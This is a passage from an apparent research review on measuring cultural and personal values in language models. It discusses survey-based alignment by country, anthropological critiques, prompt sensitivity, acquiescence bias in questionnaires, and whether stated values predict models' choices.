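Even if country accounts for only a small share of the differences in people's values, it might still account for more than anything else a developer could find out about a user. Wightman, Bied and De Bie tested this with the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Of the 47 questions they used, 21 were the portraits of the short PVQ, and the rest concerned subjects such as trust, climate change and gender equality. They put each question to each of ten models 20 times and took the model's most frequent answer. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They dropped any question that at least one model refused every time.

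For each question, they computed how closely a person's answer matched a model's:

alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If a person answers 2 on a six-point scale and the model answers 5, the alignment is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Averaging over the questions gives each person one score for each model.

Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, with a gap of 0.09, or about half a step on a six-point scale. The widest gap for any single trait was smaller, at 0.051, and separated Protestants from Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents. People who felt most comfortable on their household income were 0.039 closer to the models than those who felt least comfortable, and women were about 0.01 closer than men. Better-educated people were also closer. Age had no consistent effect, because some models were closer to the young and others to the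 old.

This comparison favours country somewhat, since the two extremes among 30 groups will tend to be further apart than the extremes among a handful. A fairer comparison is how much of the variation in individual scores each factor explains. Country alone explained 7% for one Mistral model, 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. That was at least about as much as all 15 traits together, which included age, education, income, occupation and religion. Country and traits combined explained between 28% and 43%, so each explains some variation that the other doesn't, and more than half remains unexplained.

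National averages might differ only because countries have different mixes of residents. To check, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that each country had roughly the same mix of traits as the whole sample. The spread of the national averages fell by less than a tenth for nine of the ten models. However, the reweighting left noticeable differences in religious denomination, the trait with the widest gap, so some of the apparent effect of country may be an effect of religion.

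All these percentages measure how close people's answers are to a model's, not what people value. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, people who answer 1 and 5 get the same score, although they disagree as much as the scale allows. A model that tends to answer near the middle is never far from anyone, so it can score well without matching anyone's view. Some of the ten models tended to choose middle options, though Wightman and colleagues found that people's own tendency to give extreme or moderate answers did not explain the main differences between groups.

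When they used only the PVQ portraits, country explained much less for most of the models, and less relative to the other traits. They suggest that the broader questions mainly capture a country's political climate and media. Nationality is then a better stand-in for opinions on current issues than for values in Schwartz's sense, at least within Europe.

### Objections from anthropology

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to sorting people into fixed categories, even when those categories include religion and education as well as nationality. They argue that researchers treat culture as a sum of data points, such as "Singaporeans value being on time", and call a model culturally aligned if its answers resemble a benchmark, without explaining why that benchmark matters. They liken culture to a fractal, which has detail at every scale. Someone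 who studied Singapore, then one neighbourhood, then one family, would keep finding differences.

They propose choosing a narrow context first and then aiming for "thick outputs", a term they adapt from thick description for replies that fit what the user's words mean in her own setting. They would evaluate these replies through feedback from culturally diverse users and ethnographic study of real conversations. A developer could check whether this adds anything to a benchmark. Suppose nurses in one Singapore hospital and nurses elsewhere independently judge the same chatbot replies to patients' families. If the Singapore nurses agree with one another more than with the outsiders, and object to replies that passed the benchmark, they have found something the benchmark missed.

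Orlowski and colleagues also conclude that cultural alignment is meaningful only for individual interactions and is not a general property of a model. This goes too far. Some doctors are more tactful than others, even though they show their tact in one consultation at a time. Similarly, how often a model's replies suit its users is a property of the model, though it depends on which conversations the researcher samples.

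Culture also affects tasks that nobody labels as cultural. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, which benchmarks built around English rarely reflect. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, use this example to criticize the "trivia-centered paradigm", their term for testing models on isolated facts or survey answers. They also doubt that a nation has a single position. Many Americans put public safety first when discussing gun control, even though ChatGPT's habit of framing the issue in terms of individual liberty may seem typically American.

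Oh and colleagues want researchers to design tasks and scoring rules together with the communities concerned. They don't test this empirically, but a test would be fairly easy to run. Korean office workers could help write a test of workplace emails, and researchers could see whether it ranks models differently from an existing benchmark. The researchers could then ask other Korean office workers which model's emails they would send. The email example is itself a generalisation about a whole country, but it seems useful. This suggests that national categories do more harm when researchers leave them unexamined than when they state and test them.

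Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, raises the deeper objection that a national average treats a community as a collection of separate individuals, whereas many societies understand a person through relationships and obligations. Better sampling wouldn't solve this, because what a son owes his father is part of their relationship, not a quantity that each of them has separately. Schmer-Galunder also cites the physicist Norman Campbell's idea that things are truly measurable only if they add up, as lengths do, and concludes that love and justice are not. That criterion would rule out too much, including temperature. Mixing two litres of water that are each at 40 degrees doesn't produce water at 80 degrees, but the average temperature in July is still useful.

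The Balinese cockfight, an example Schmer-Galunder takes from Geertz, is a better argument against inferring values from behaviour. Two owners may bet equal amounts even though one bird is visibly weaker, and a man may stake a large part of his annual income on a fight. Anyone who inferred the men's values from their bets would think them reckless, but Geertz interprets the bets as being about allegiance and saving face. If he was right, men should back an ally's bird even when they expect it to lose, and other researchers could test this too by counting how often they do.

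Schmer-Galunder would give communities more authority over how others interpret their values, and would protect parts of life such as friendship from optimisation. Researchers could try the first idea by showing people the conclusions drawn from their answers and recording how often they reject them. The second is a moral proposal that no measurement could settle. Schmer-Galunder offers "not a roadmap but a reorientation", and admits that fieldwork, which takes one to three years, is impractical here.

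### What averages are still good for

Researchers who use national averages can reply that their aim is to detect gross skew, which averages do well. If a model's answers are consistently close to Sweden's average and far from Bulgaria's, that is important for the developer to know, however much Bulgarians differ among themselves. A national average is also a reasonable default when a developer knows only a user's country.

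Finer categories also need far more data. The European survey had about 1,670 respondents per country. Splitting each country by five levels of education, five age groups and four religious groups would create 100 cells with about 17 people in each. With the variance of 2 from the earlier example, the standard error of an average based on *n* people is √(2/*n*). That is 0.03 points for a country and 0.34 for a cell, or about a third of the one-point gap between countries A and B. To estimate every cell as precisely as a country, researchers would need a hundred times as many respondents, or about five million. Wightman and colleagues split each country by only one trait at a time, and still had to leave some cells blank because they had fewer than 30 people.

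Researchers don't always need to survey people with every combination of traits in every country, though. If education shifts people's answers by about the same amount everywhere, they can estimate its effect from the whole sample and add it to the effects of country, age and religion. This seems to work fairly well in Europe. When Wightman and colleagues let traits and countries combine in more complicated ways, they explained only moderately more of the variation. So the expense of finer categories is a weaker reason to ignore education and religion than it first appears, though the pattern may not hold on other continents.

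Ethnographic accounts are harder to compare and repeat than survey results. Two fieldworkers in different towns may notice different things, and if one describes a community as dutiful and the other describes theirs as loyal, it is hard to tell which community cares more about its parents. Fieldwork is also too slow for a developer who has to choose between two versions of a model this month. It is more useful for deciding what surveys should ask. Suppose an ethnographer finds that people in one town "consult" their parents only after they have made up their minds, as a courtesy. Survey researchers could then ask thousands of people in other towns separately about the courtesy and about who makes the decision.

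## Does a language model report the same values when the question is reworded?

Wightman and colleagues asked a model each question 20 times, which tests whether it gives the same answer to the same words, but not whether the answer would stay the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a friendlier instruction or a reversed list of options. If the answer would change, a claim like "this model has Swedish values" may describe the prompt more than the model.

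In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and placed the models on the map with 107 countries and territories. The models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, for example, was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

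Tao and colleagues allowed for differences in wording by averaging the results over ten versions of their prompt, except for GPT-3, for which they used only one. Each version told the model that it was an "average human being" or a near-synonym, such as "typical person" or "world citizen". Averaging reduces the effect of an odd response to one phrase, but all ten versions had the same neutral tone. Telling the model to answer as an average person also makes the results harder to interpret. If it then answers like a Finn, it has made a factual mistake about humanity, which may or may not affect the advice it gives.

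Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's for 71% of the countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland.

### Stability, extrapolation and steering

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind studies of how closely language models match different cultures, including the assumption that a model's closeness to a culture is stable across ways of asking. The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers took 180 survey questions with answers from 15 countries, reversed the order of the answer options so that "not at all important" might come first, and asked for either a number or the full text of an option. The average shift in a model's answers was often larger than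 the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also looked for values that models might express indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters to sound, for instance, individualist or collectivist, with 100 letters for each of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The models then judged the letters under four changes of procedure:

- comparing two letters, or rating each separately
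- giving reasons first, or only a rating
- using a scale with four, five or six points
- answering as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

The change had an effect with a p-value below 0.01 in 13 of the 24 combinations of dimension and procedure. Asking for reasons had a large effect on ratings for long-term orientation (0.770) and almost none on ratings for power distance (0.015).

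Some of these changes are meaningful. A career coach might reasonably admire a letter that a hiring manager finds boastful. Khan and colleagues also cite evidence that people judge options differently when they see them side by side, and that the design of a rating scale affects the ratings people give. The researchers didn't ask recruiters to rate the same letters, so the experiment can't show whether models are less consistent than people.

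Another assumption is that a model close to a culture on a few issues will be close to it on the rest. Khan and colleagues had each model answer Hofstede's survey on behalf of 13 countries. They grouped the countries using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then using every smaller set, and checked how well the groupings agreed. With few dimensions, agreement was close to chance. The same was true of answers from real people in those countries, so the result reflects Hofstede's dimensions more than a defect in the models. Even so, matching Finland on ten questions is not a good reason to call a model culturally Finnish.

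The last assumption is that prompts can steer a model towards a culture. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between models and countries was 6.14 times the average distance between countries. The ratio was 1.94 when software had optimised the prompt using real answers. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a nation's views than a model is.

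That comparison may be unfair to the models. A country's score is presumably an average, whereas a model has to pick one option, as a single person would. In the earlier example of countries A and B, residents were on average further from their own country's average than the two averages were from each other. A real Brazilian might therefore also score far from Brazil's average on this measure. In that light, a ratio of 1.94 is not strong evidence against a model, though 6.14 is.

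The form of the answer matters too, though less clearly. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, told GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. The model either picked an option, reasoned before picking, or wrote something longer, such as an editorial. Its similarity to American answers was 0.66, 0.71 and 0.70 respectively. Bravansky and colleagues call the variation significant, but the uncertainty intervals for the three formats overlap in every country. The share of replies without a classifiable position changed more, rising from under 2% when the model only picked an option to 29–40% in longer texts. The similarity scores exclude those replies.

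### Comparing noise with signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, returned to the Inglehart-Welzel map with twelve models. For each question, they gave a model the same prompt ten times and calculated the standard deviation of its answers, σ_seed. They then tried 30 instructions, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and calculated the standard deviation across those, σ_prompt. Their noise-to-signal ratio is:

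NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

They count a ratio above 1 as a failure. Of 117 valid combinations of a model and a question, 49 failed, or 42%.

Whether a measurement passes depends partly on how one combines the two kinds of noise. Suppose σ_seed is 0.4, σ_prompt is 0.8 and σ_culture is 1.0. Adding the noise gives (0.4 + 0.8) / 1.0 = 1.2, which fails. But independent errors partly cancel out, so statisticians usually add their squares and take the root, which gives √(0.4² + 0.8²) / 1.0 = 0.89, a pass. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this alternative and call their own method a conservative upper bound on noise. However, using an upper bound makes failures more common, so it favors the claim that measurements fail. The root is never smaller than the sum divided by √2, so any combination with a ratio above 1.41 by simple addition would fail under either method, including at least the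 14 with a ratio above 2.

σ_culture is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers, so despite its name it doesn't measure differences between cultures. If all the models gave nearly the same answer to a question, σ_culture would be close to zero, and the ratio could be very large even if each model answered steadily. Suppose the noise is 1.2 points, the models differ by 1.0 and countries differ by 2.4. The ratio is then 1.2 for telling the models apart but 0.5 for telling which country a model resembles. Adding or removing models would also change σ_culture, and with it the other models' ratios.

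Many of the models are small or old. Nine of the twelve have at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other three are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The median ratio was 0.46 for these three and 1.05 for the nine small models. Despite its group's lower median, GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions.

The effect of tone doesn't depend on the ratio. Changing the tone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.41 map units, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study. It moved another, Qwen2.5-3B, by only 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings, but the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes were small.

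Rewording a question could also matter. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the median ratio for that question was 1.45 rather than 0.95. They changed the wording partly because one model kept refusing to answer the original.

Even so, the broad result of Tao and colleagues held up. All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half, including four from Chinese developers. The other two refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, or about national pride. We can therefore be fairly confident that these models give self-expressive answers to these questions in English, but not that a particular model is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands.

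### Rankings hold better than scores

A developer may only need to know which of two models gives more secular answers. That comparison can hold even if both models' scores change with how the question is asked. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GYROval* on 20 models with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible choices. The choice was between obedience and emancipation on one axis, and between sacred and secular values on the other. The scenarios covered seven topics and put the model in four roles: giving advice, acting for a user, choosing on someone's behalf, and judging someone else's actions. Eleven models also answered in Russian and at a second *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

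To compare the rankings, Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if every ranking is identical and averages 1/*m* if *m* rankings are random. It converts into an average correlation between pairs of rankings:

average correlation = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

Across the four roles, *W* was 0.740 for obedience and emancipation, which gives (4 × 0.740 − 1) / 3 = 0.65. The full results were:

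| What changed | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Language | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Topic | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |

All of these correlations are better than chance. Those for topic and role could not have reached 1, because each topic and role had its own scenarios. Didenko and colleagues estimate that even perfectly stable models would have scored only 0.56 across roles on the sacred–secular axis, but the observed 0.35 is still well below that. Models near the top tended to stay there, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role. Models in the middle moved a lot; for example, gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th on the sacred–secular axis.

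Absolute scores varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the scenario. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular option 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% of the time when judging someone else. They chose it in 55% of the scenarios about science and 76% of those about family. A score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of scenarios.

But changing the role or topic changes more than the wording. A person, too, might accept a stranger defying his parents but be less willing to defy parents on a friend's behalf. Some of this variation could be a reasonable response to the situation, and scoring each role separately would capture it.

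Didenko and colleagues used only one prompt template in GYROval, so they didn't test rewording in the narrow sense. They also kept the two options in a fixed order, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role, topic and language, and its high rank would look like a stable value. They report that a pilot study found no substantial order effects, but its details have not survived. Running every scenario in both orders would show whether option order affects the scores.

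A ranking is also more stable when the models differ more. Didenko and colleagues contrast their results with those of *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which compared nine models in five deployment settings and found an average *W* of 0.66 for emotions and personality traits. Those models typically differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so tiny changes could reorder them, whereas the models in GYROval were up to 29 points apart.

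### Evidence for consistent values

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that models were fairly consistent even when the wording changed. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving, and compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open formats, and four languages. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the 165 human participants, or more so. On the study's measure of inconsistency, which runs from 0 to about 0.46 for questions with two answers, people averaged 0.29 across related questions and Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.19. Llama 3, like the people, was much less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights.

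The comparison favours the models, though. Moore and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to each answer, but for people they had only the answer. A person who is torn and says yes once and no once therefore counts as completely inconsistent, while a model that gives yes and no a probability of one half every time counts as perfectly consistent, although it has no discernible view. Sampling one answer at a time from the models would have made the comparison fairer.

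In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues make the stronger claim that value systems emerge in language models. They base this on the choices 23 models made between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. For each model, they fitted all the choices with a single *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the model favours it. The fit was good and improved as models became more capable. Newer models show the same coherence. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to some of the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, correctly predicted 94% of their other choices on average. This accuracy does not show whether the rankings guide what a model does.

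A model that chooses coherently in one question format may still choose differently in another. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries and found a similar kind of hierarchy when GPT-4o had to favour one side. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

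A forced choice can produce a coherent ranking even when the chooser has little or no preference. Someone who thinks two charities equally good, but has to pick one, might always take the one that comes first in the alphabet. Her choices would fit a single ranking but reveal nothing about how much she values the charities' work. The neutral answers aren't conclusive either, since GPT-4o may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply to a question about whose life is worth more. A developer testing for bias could ask the question with and without a neutral option, then vary the number of lives on each side to see how large a difference it takes to change the neutral answer.

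Newer models can also react strongly to emphasis. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting dilemma. The models chose one of the options in 4.3% of trials when the text stressed the risk to the individual and in 68.8% when it stressed cooperation.

### Do models pass the test of reverse-worded questions?

Many personality questionnaires contain a built-in check. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who agrees with both may just have a habit of agreeing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this check to compare 56 models with 20,993 people who had answered the same 300 personality items. They describe an answer *x* as:

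*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the trait, *b* is a bias towards one end of the scale, and *ε* is random error. The sign *k* is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-worded ones, so the trait pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If *F* is a respondent's average answer to ordinary items and *R* the average for reverse-worded ones, the estimates are:

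*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

*b* = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

Suppose a woman averages 4.2 on the ordinary items about worrying and 1.8 on the reverse-worded ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the difference between her averages is 1.2, so her trait score is 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, and her bias is 0. A model that averages 4.2 and 4.0 on the same items has a trait score of 3.1 and a bias of 1.1. A questionnaire with only ordinary items would give both a score of 4.2, making the model look as anxious as the woman.

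Across five personality traits, the correlation between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Meyer and colleagues calculated that bias accounted for 81–90% of the systematic differences between models, compared with 9–16% for people.

They then looked at 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk. On those with few or no reverse-worded items, models' answers had an alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a reliable measure. On those balanced between regular and reverse-worded items, alpha fell to about zero. The models could be choosing similar points on the response scale regardless of the question, so high internal consistency is poor evidence that a human questionnaire measures the same trait in models as in people.

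The percentages exaggerate the problem for the best models. If developers train their assistants to be similarly calm and friendly, their traits will differ little, and even a small bias will account for most of the variation. Of the 56 models, 46 had downloadable weights, and some of these had as few as 1 billion parameters. Five models gave the same number in answer to every item. The ten commercial models were less biased. Their bias matched the median person's on two traits and was about twice as large on two others.

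Meyer and colleagues didn't test value questionnaires, and their result applies only partly to Schwartz's. The PVQ has no reverse-worded portraits, so it can't reveal a habit of agreeing. But its standard scoring subtracts a respondent's overall average, which removes any bias that raises every answer by the same amount. A model that answered 5 to everything would score zero on every value, a flat profile that wouldn't mislead. If researchers skip this step, the bias stays in the model's scores.

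Subtracting the average doesn't help if a model recognises what a portrait is about and gives the answer that its training favours. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports a test of this, in which researchers rewrote the 40-item PVQ so that each portrait described the same value less obviously. Training a model to follow instructions made its answers to the original portraits depend more on which value was described, but this increase disappeared with the rewritten ones. The experiment compared only four pairs of models, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that some apparently stable value profiles depend on recognisable wording.

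Researchers can also draw wrong conclusions from reverse-worded items by scoring them incorrectly. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit that compared people's answers, already reversed in the data file, with models' unreversed ones. With consistent scoring and a better index of agreement, GPT-5.4-mini's apparent shift towards agreeing with everything fell from 1.29 to 0.21. Meyer and colleagues probably avoided this mistake, because the human correlations in their data are strongly negative, as they should be for unreversed answers.

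### Unstable models and stable people

A combative prompt moves Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, but the positions of Finns and Jordanians on the map don't change. The shift is evidence about the model and about the use of a ten-question survey on it. It doesn't show that human values are unstable or depend on context. Consistent answers from a model wouldn't show that human values are stable or independent of context either, since a program that answered 3 to every question would be stable however much people changed their minds. Bravansky and colleagues present the context-dependence of human values and the variability of GPT-4o's answers as parts of one argument against fixed cultural targets, but each part needs its own evidence.

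Evidence about people's values has to come from asking people, which Moore and colleagues did on a small scale. Their participants often gave different answers to related questions about the same topic. This doesn't necessarily mean their values were unstable because, as Moore and colleagues point out, someone can think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal, or the reverse.

A model's instability becomes a problem for measuring human values when developers use the model in place of people, either to answer surveys or to rate other models' answers. If the model favours one end of the scale, or the second of two options, that bias enters the data as if it were public opinion. Developers can check for this bias by giving the model and a sample of people the same questions, worded in both directions and with the options in both orders.

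## Do stated values predict choices in particular situations?

A person could answer a value questionnaire the same way however researchers worded it, and still act in ways the answers didn't predict. Alignment researchers usually care about the actions. For example, a developer who measures how much users respect their parents wants to know what advice those users would welcome when a father falls ill. If the developer gives a questionnaire to a model instead, the aim is to learn what the model will advise.

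### How well value scores predict what people do

Psychologists have usually found "weak to moderate" relations between people's values and their behaviour, according to Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* By convention, psychologists call a correlation of about 0.1 weak and one of about 0.3 moderate. Suppose we pick two people at random. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, the probability that the one with the higher score also shows more of the behaviour is:

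1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher value score will also show more of the related behaviour 53% of the time if the correlation is 0.1, 60% if it is 0.3 and 67% if it is 0.5, assuming a bivariate normal distribution. Value scores can therefore help predict how groups differ, but they predict any one person's behaviour poorly.

Some values predict behaviour better than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong relations between values and behaviour for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. The weaker relations may be partly due to people often following norms whatever their own values. Schwartz's theory splits honouring one's parents among tradition, conformity and benevolence, so only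 the tradition score is likely to predict much about how people treat their parents.

Values also predict behaviour better among people who rate them as highly important. Lee and colleagues found this even for behaviour with tight practical limits, such as how much people spent on clothes and shoes. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found the same pattern in Australian adults' behaviour one and two years after their values were measured. An average correlation therefore understates how well value scores predict the behaviour of the people who care most.

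Much of this research relies on people's own reports of their behaviour, and someone who thinks of herself as dutiful may remember more of her dutiful acts. But reported behaviours tend to match the values that the theory links to them. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of 19 values correlated more strongly with their own set of behaviours than with any of the other 18, while chance alone would produce about one such match.

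A value may also fail to guide action because nothing in the situation brings it to mind. In experiments by Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland (2002), reminding people of environmental values led them to make greener consumer choices, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes a study in which people chose between two courses of action that expressed different values. Their values predicted their choices, but no longer did so after the researchers controlled for how attractive each option seemed. Values apparently influenced choices by making some options more attractive.

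Suppose the daughter who is considering a job abroad gets an offer that mentions only the salary and a flat. She may not think of her mother until she has signed, but her high score for honouring her parents could still be accurate. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *value traits*, a person's lasting priorities, from *value states*, what matters to them at a given moment. A questionnaire that names no situation is meant to measure value traits.

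### Inferring values from conversation

People's everyday talk might show what they care about in practice better than a questionnaire does. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Day behaved like a friend and was not instructed to ask about values. The participants also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, and a language model then answered the same items on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

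The model matched the participants' answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. Chance could account for much of the second figure, because two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. Yun and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Its median across the 19 values was 0.26. For freedom of thought, the model was within one point 75% of the time but kappa was only 0.01, presumably because most people gave similar answers.

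Some of the errors came from what people happened to talk about. One man rated his desire for a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model scored it 2 because the subject had never come up. Another had mentioned a cheap kebab, which the model treated as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. However, a woman who gave herself 5 for caring about nature accepted the model's 2 as fair, because she cared a lot but did little about it. Both scores may have been accurate, hers for what she valued and the model's for how she lived. When the participants compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers.

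### "Knowing But Not Doing"

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares questionnaire answers with choices in situations drawn from 3,000 Reddit requests for advice, on subjects from careers to marriage. Two language models wrote actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one question, a mother learns that the father of her three-year-old son is taking the boy to his new partner's house without consulting her. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about their agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy a bouncy castle, or remind the father of their family traditions.

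Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered these questions and the 40-item PVQ. Fifty-five Americans also answered the PVQ and about 110 of the questions each. Huang, Qin and colleagues kept the 47 people who passed enough attention checks, then compared PVQ scores on the ten values with how often people or models chose the option expressing each value. The correlation was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models, which they call a "knowledge-action gap".

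These figures appear to come from average profiles, so each correlation uses only ten points. If we treat the ten values as a random sample, the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.83 for people and from −0.39 to 0.79 for models. We therefore can't tell from this study whether the gap is larger in models. Because the study compares averages, we also can't tell how well one person's scores predict that person's choices.

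Some options are also better advice than others, whatever values they express. Proposing a meeting, for example, seems sensible in any case. If the options for power tend to sound bossy and those for tradition sound stilted, most people will avoid them, including many who care about power or tradition. That could explain why people's average choices correlated at 0.99 with the models'. Individuals differed much more from one another, but some of that is probably noise, since each person answered only about 110 queries and most models answered 75,000. The researchers could check this by asking other people how sensible each option is, then using only questions whose options get similar ratings.

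The gap between the models' stated values and their choices doesn't seem to come from failing to recognise values. When Huang, Qin and colleagues told four models to choose the option that best fitted a named value, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. They did somewhat worse when told to act as a person who held the value.

### The same situations as ratings, choices and free answers

A questionnaire and a set of Reddit dilemmas differ in subject as well as format. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) kept the subject constant by presenting the same 5,144 situations in several formats. The situations came from four existing collections covering social situations, everyday dilemmas, moral choices and risks from AI. Each situation had two or five ready-made responses. The researchers tested 35 configurations (models with fixed settings) of open-weight models, 20 of which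 had been trained to follow instructions or chat.

The main formats were:

- *Rating*: the model sees one response at a time and says how similar it is to its own thoughts, on a six-point scale.
- *Choice*: the model picks one of two responses, and sees each pair in both orders.
- *Free answer*: the model sees no responses and writes what should be done and why.

To test whether ratings predicted choices, Chetvergov and colleagues gave a model 1 point when it chose the response it had rated higher, 0 when it chose the other, and 0.5 when the ratings were equal. They averaged the points within each of the four collections and then across them. Only 17 configurations gave usable data, and 10 of these met all the criteria for reporting an effect. Their median score was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for random choices, and the best, Qwen3.6 27B, reached 0.86. The other seven also tended to choose the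 higher-rated response in every collection, but missed the criteria because too many of their answers were missing or invalid.

Equal ratings make a score of 0.73 hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives equal ratings to 40% of pairs and chooses its higher-rated response in 90% of the rest. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. A model that never gives equal ratings and chooses its higher-rated response 74% of the time gets the same score, although it goes against its stated preference much more often. Reporting the proportion of equal ratings would distinguish the two cases.

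The researchers also used a language model to judge which of Schwartz's ten values each response supported or opposed. This produced a value profile for each format, and they compared how the profiles ranked the values:

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Rating and choice | 0.73 |
| Choice and free answer | 0.50 |
| Rating and free answer | 0.43 |

No configuration met the standard for saying that its ratings, choices and free answers shared one profile. This doesn't show that the profiles were unrelated, because the scoring model found no value in 47% of the free answers, which left too little data for the test.

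Ratings and choices were also likely to agree more closely with each other than with free answers, because both used the same ready-made responses, while free answers were unrestricted. The model also rated responses by how closely they resembled its own thoughts, but in its free answers it said what should be done. A woman might feel that "stop speaking to him" is close to her own thoughts about her father and still advise a friend to phone her own father.

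In one situation about a divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to focusing on personal growth and building a support network. It then chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included it, and in its free answer it recommended seeing a lawyer and making a plan. Chetvergov and colleagues report the three profiles separately because averaging them would hide these differences.

They also let each model choose between its own free answer and the ready-made responses. All 17 configurations with enough data for this test preferred their own answers. The median score was 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1, where a choice that changed with the order of the options counted as 0, so the typical model chose its own answer in both orders at least 79% of the time. Models often chose their own answers even when the scoring model had found different values in those answers than in their earlier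 choices. This suggests that some of the apparent change in values came from the scoring. But models may also have preferred their free answers because they could fit them to the situation and so give better advice.

People also find it hard to label values in text. Three annotators labelled the values in 200 free answers and reached a kappa of about 0.4, which is only moderate agreement.

The weakest correlation, 0.04 based on 14 configurations, was between the value profiles from free answers and those from the 40-item PVQ. The comparison is loose because the PVQ's portraits don't correspond to the situations, but developers make the same comparison when they use a questionnaire to predict what a model will tell its users.

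### Values in real conversations

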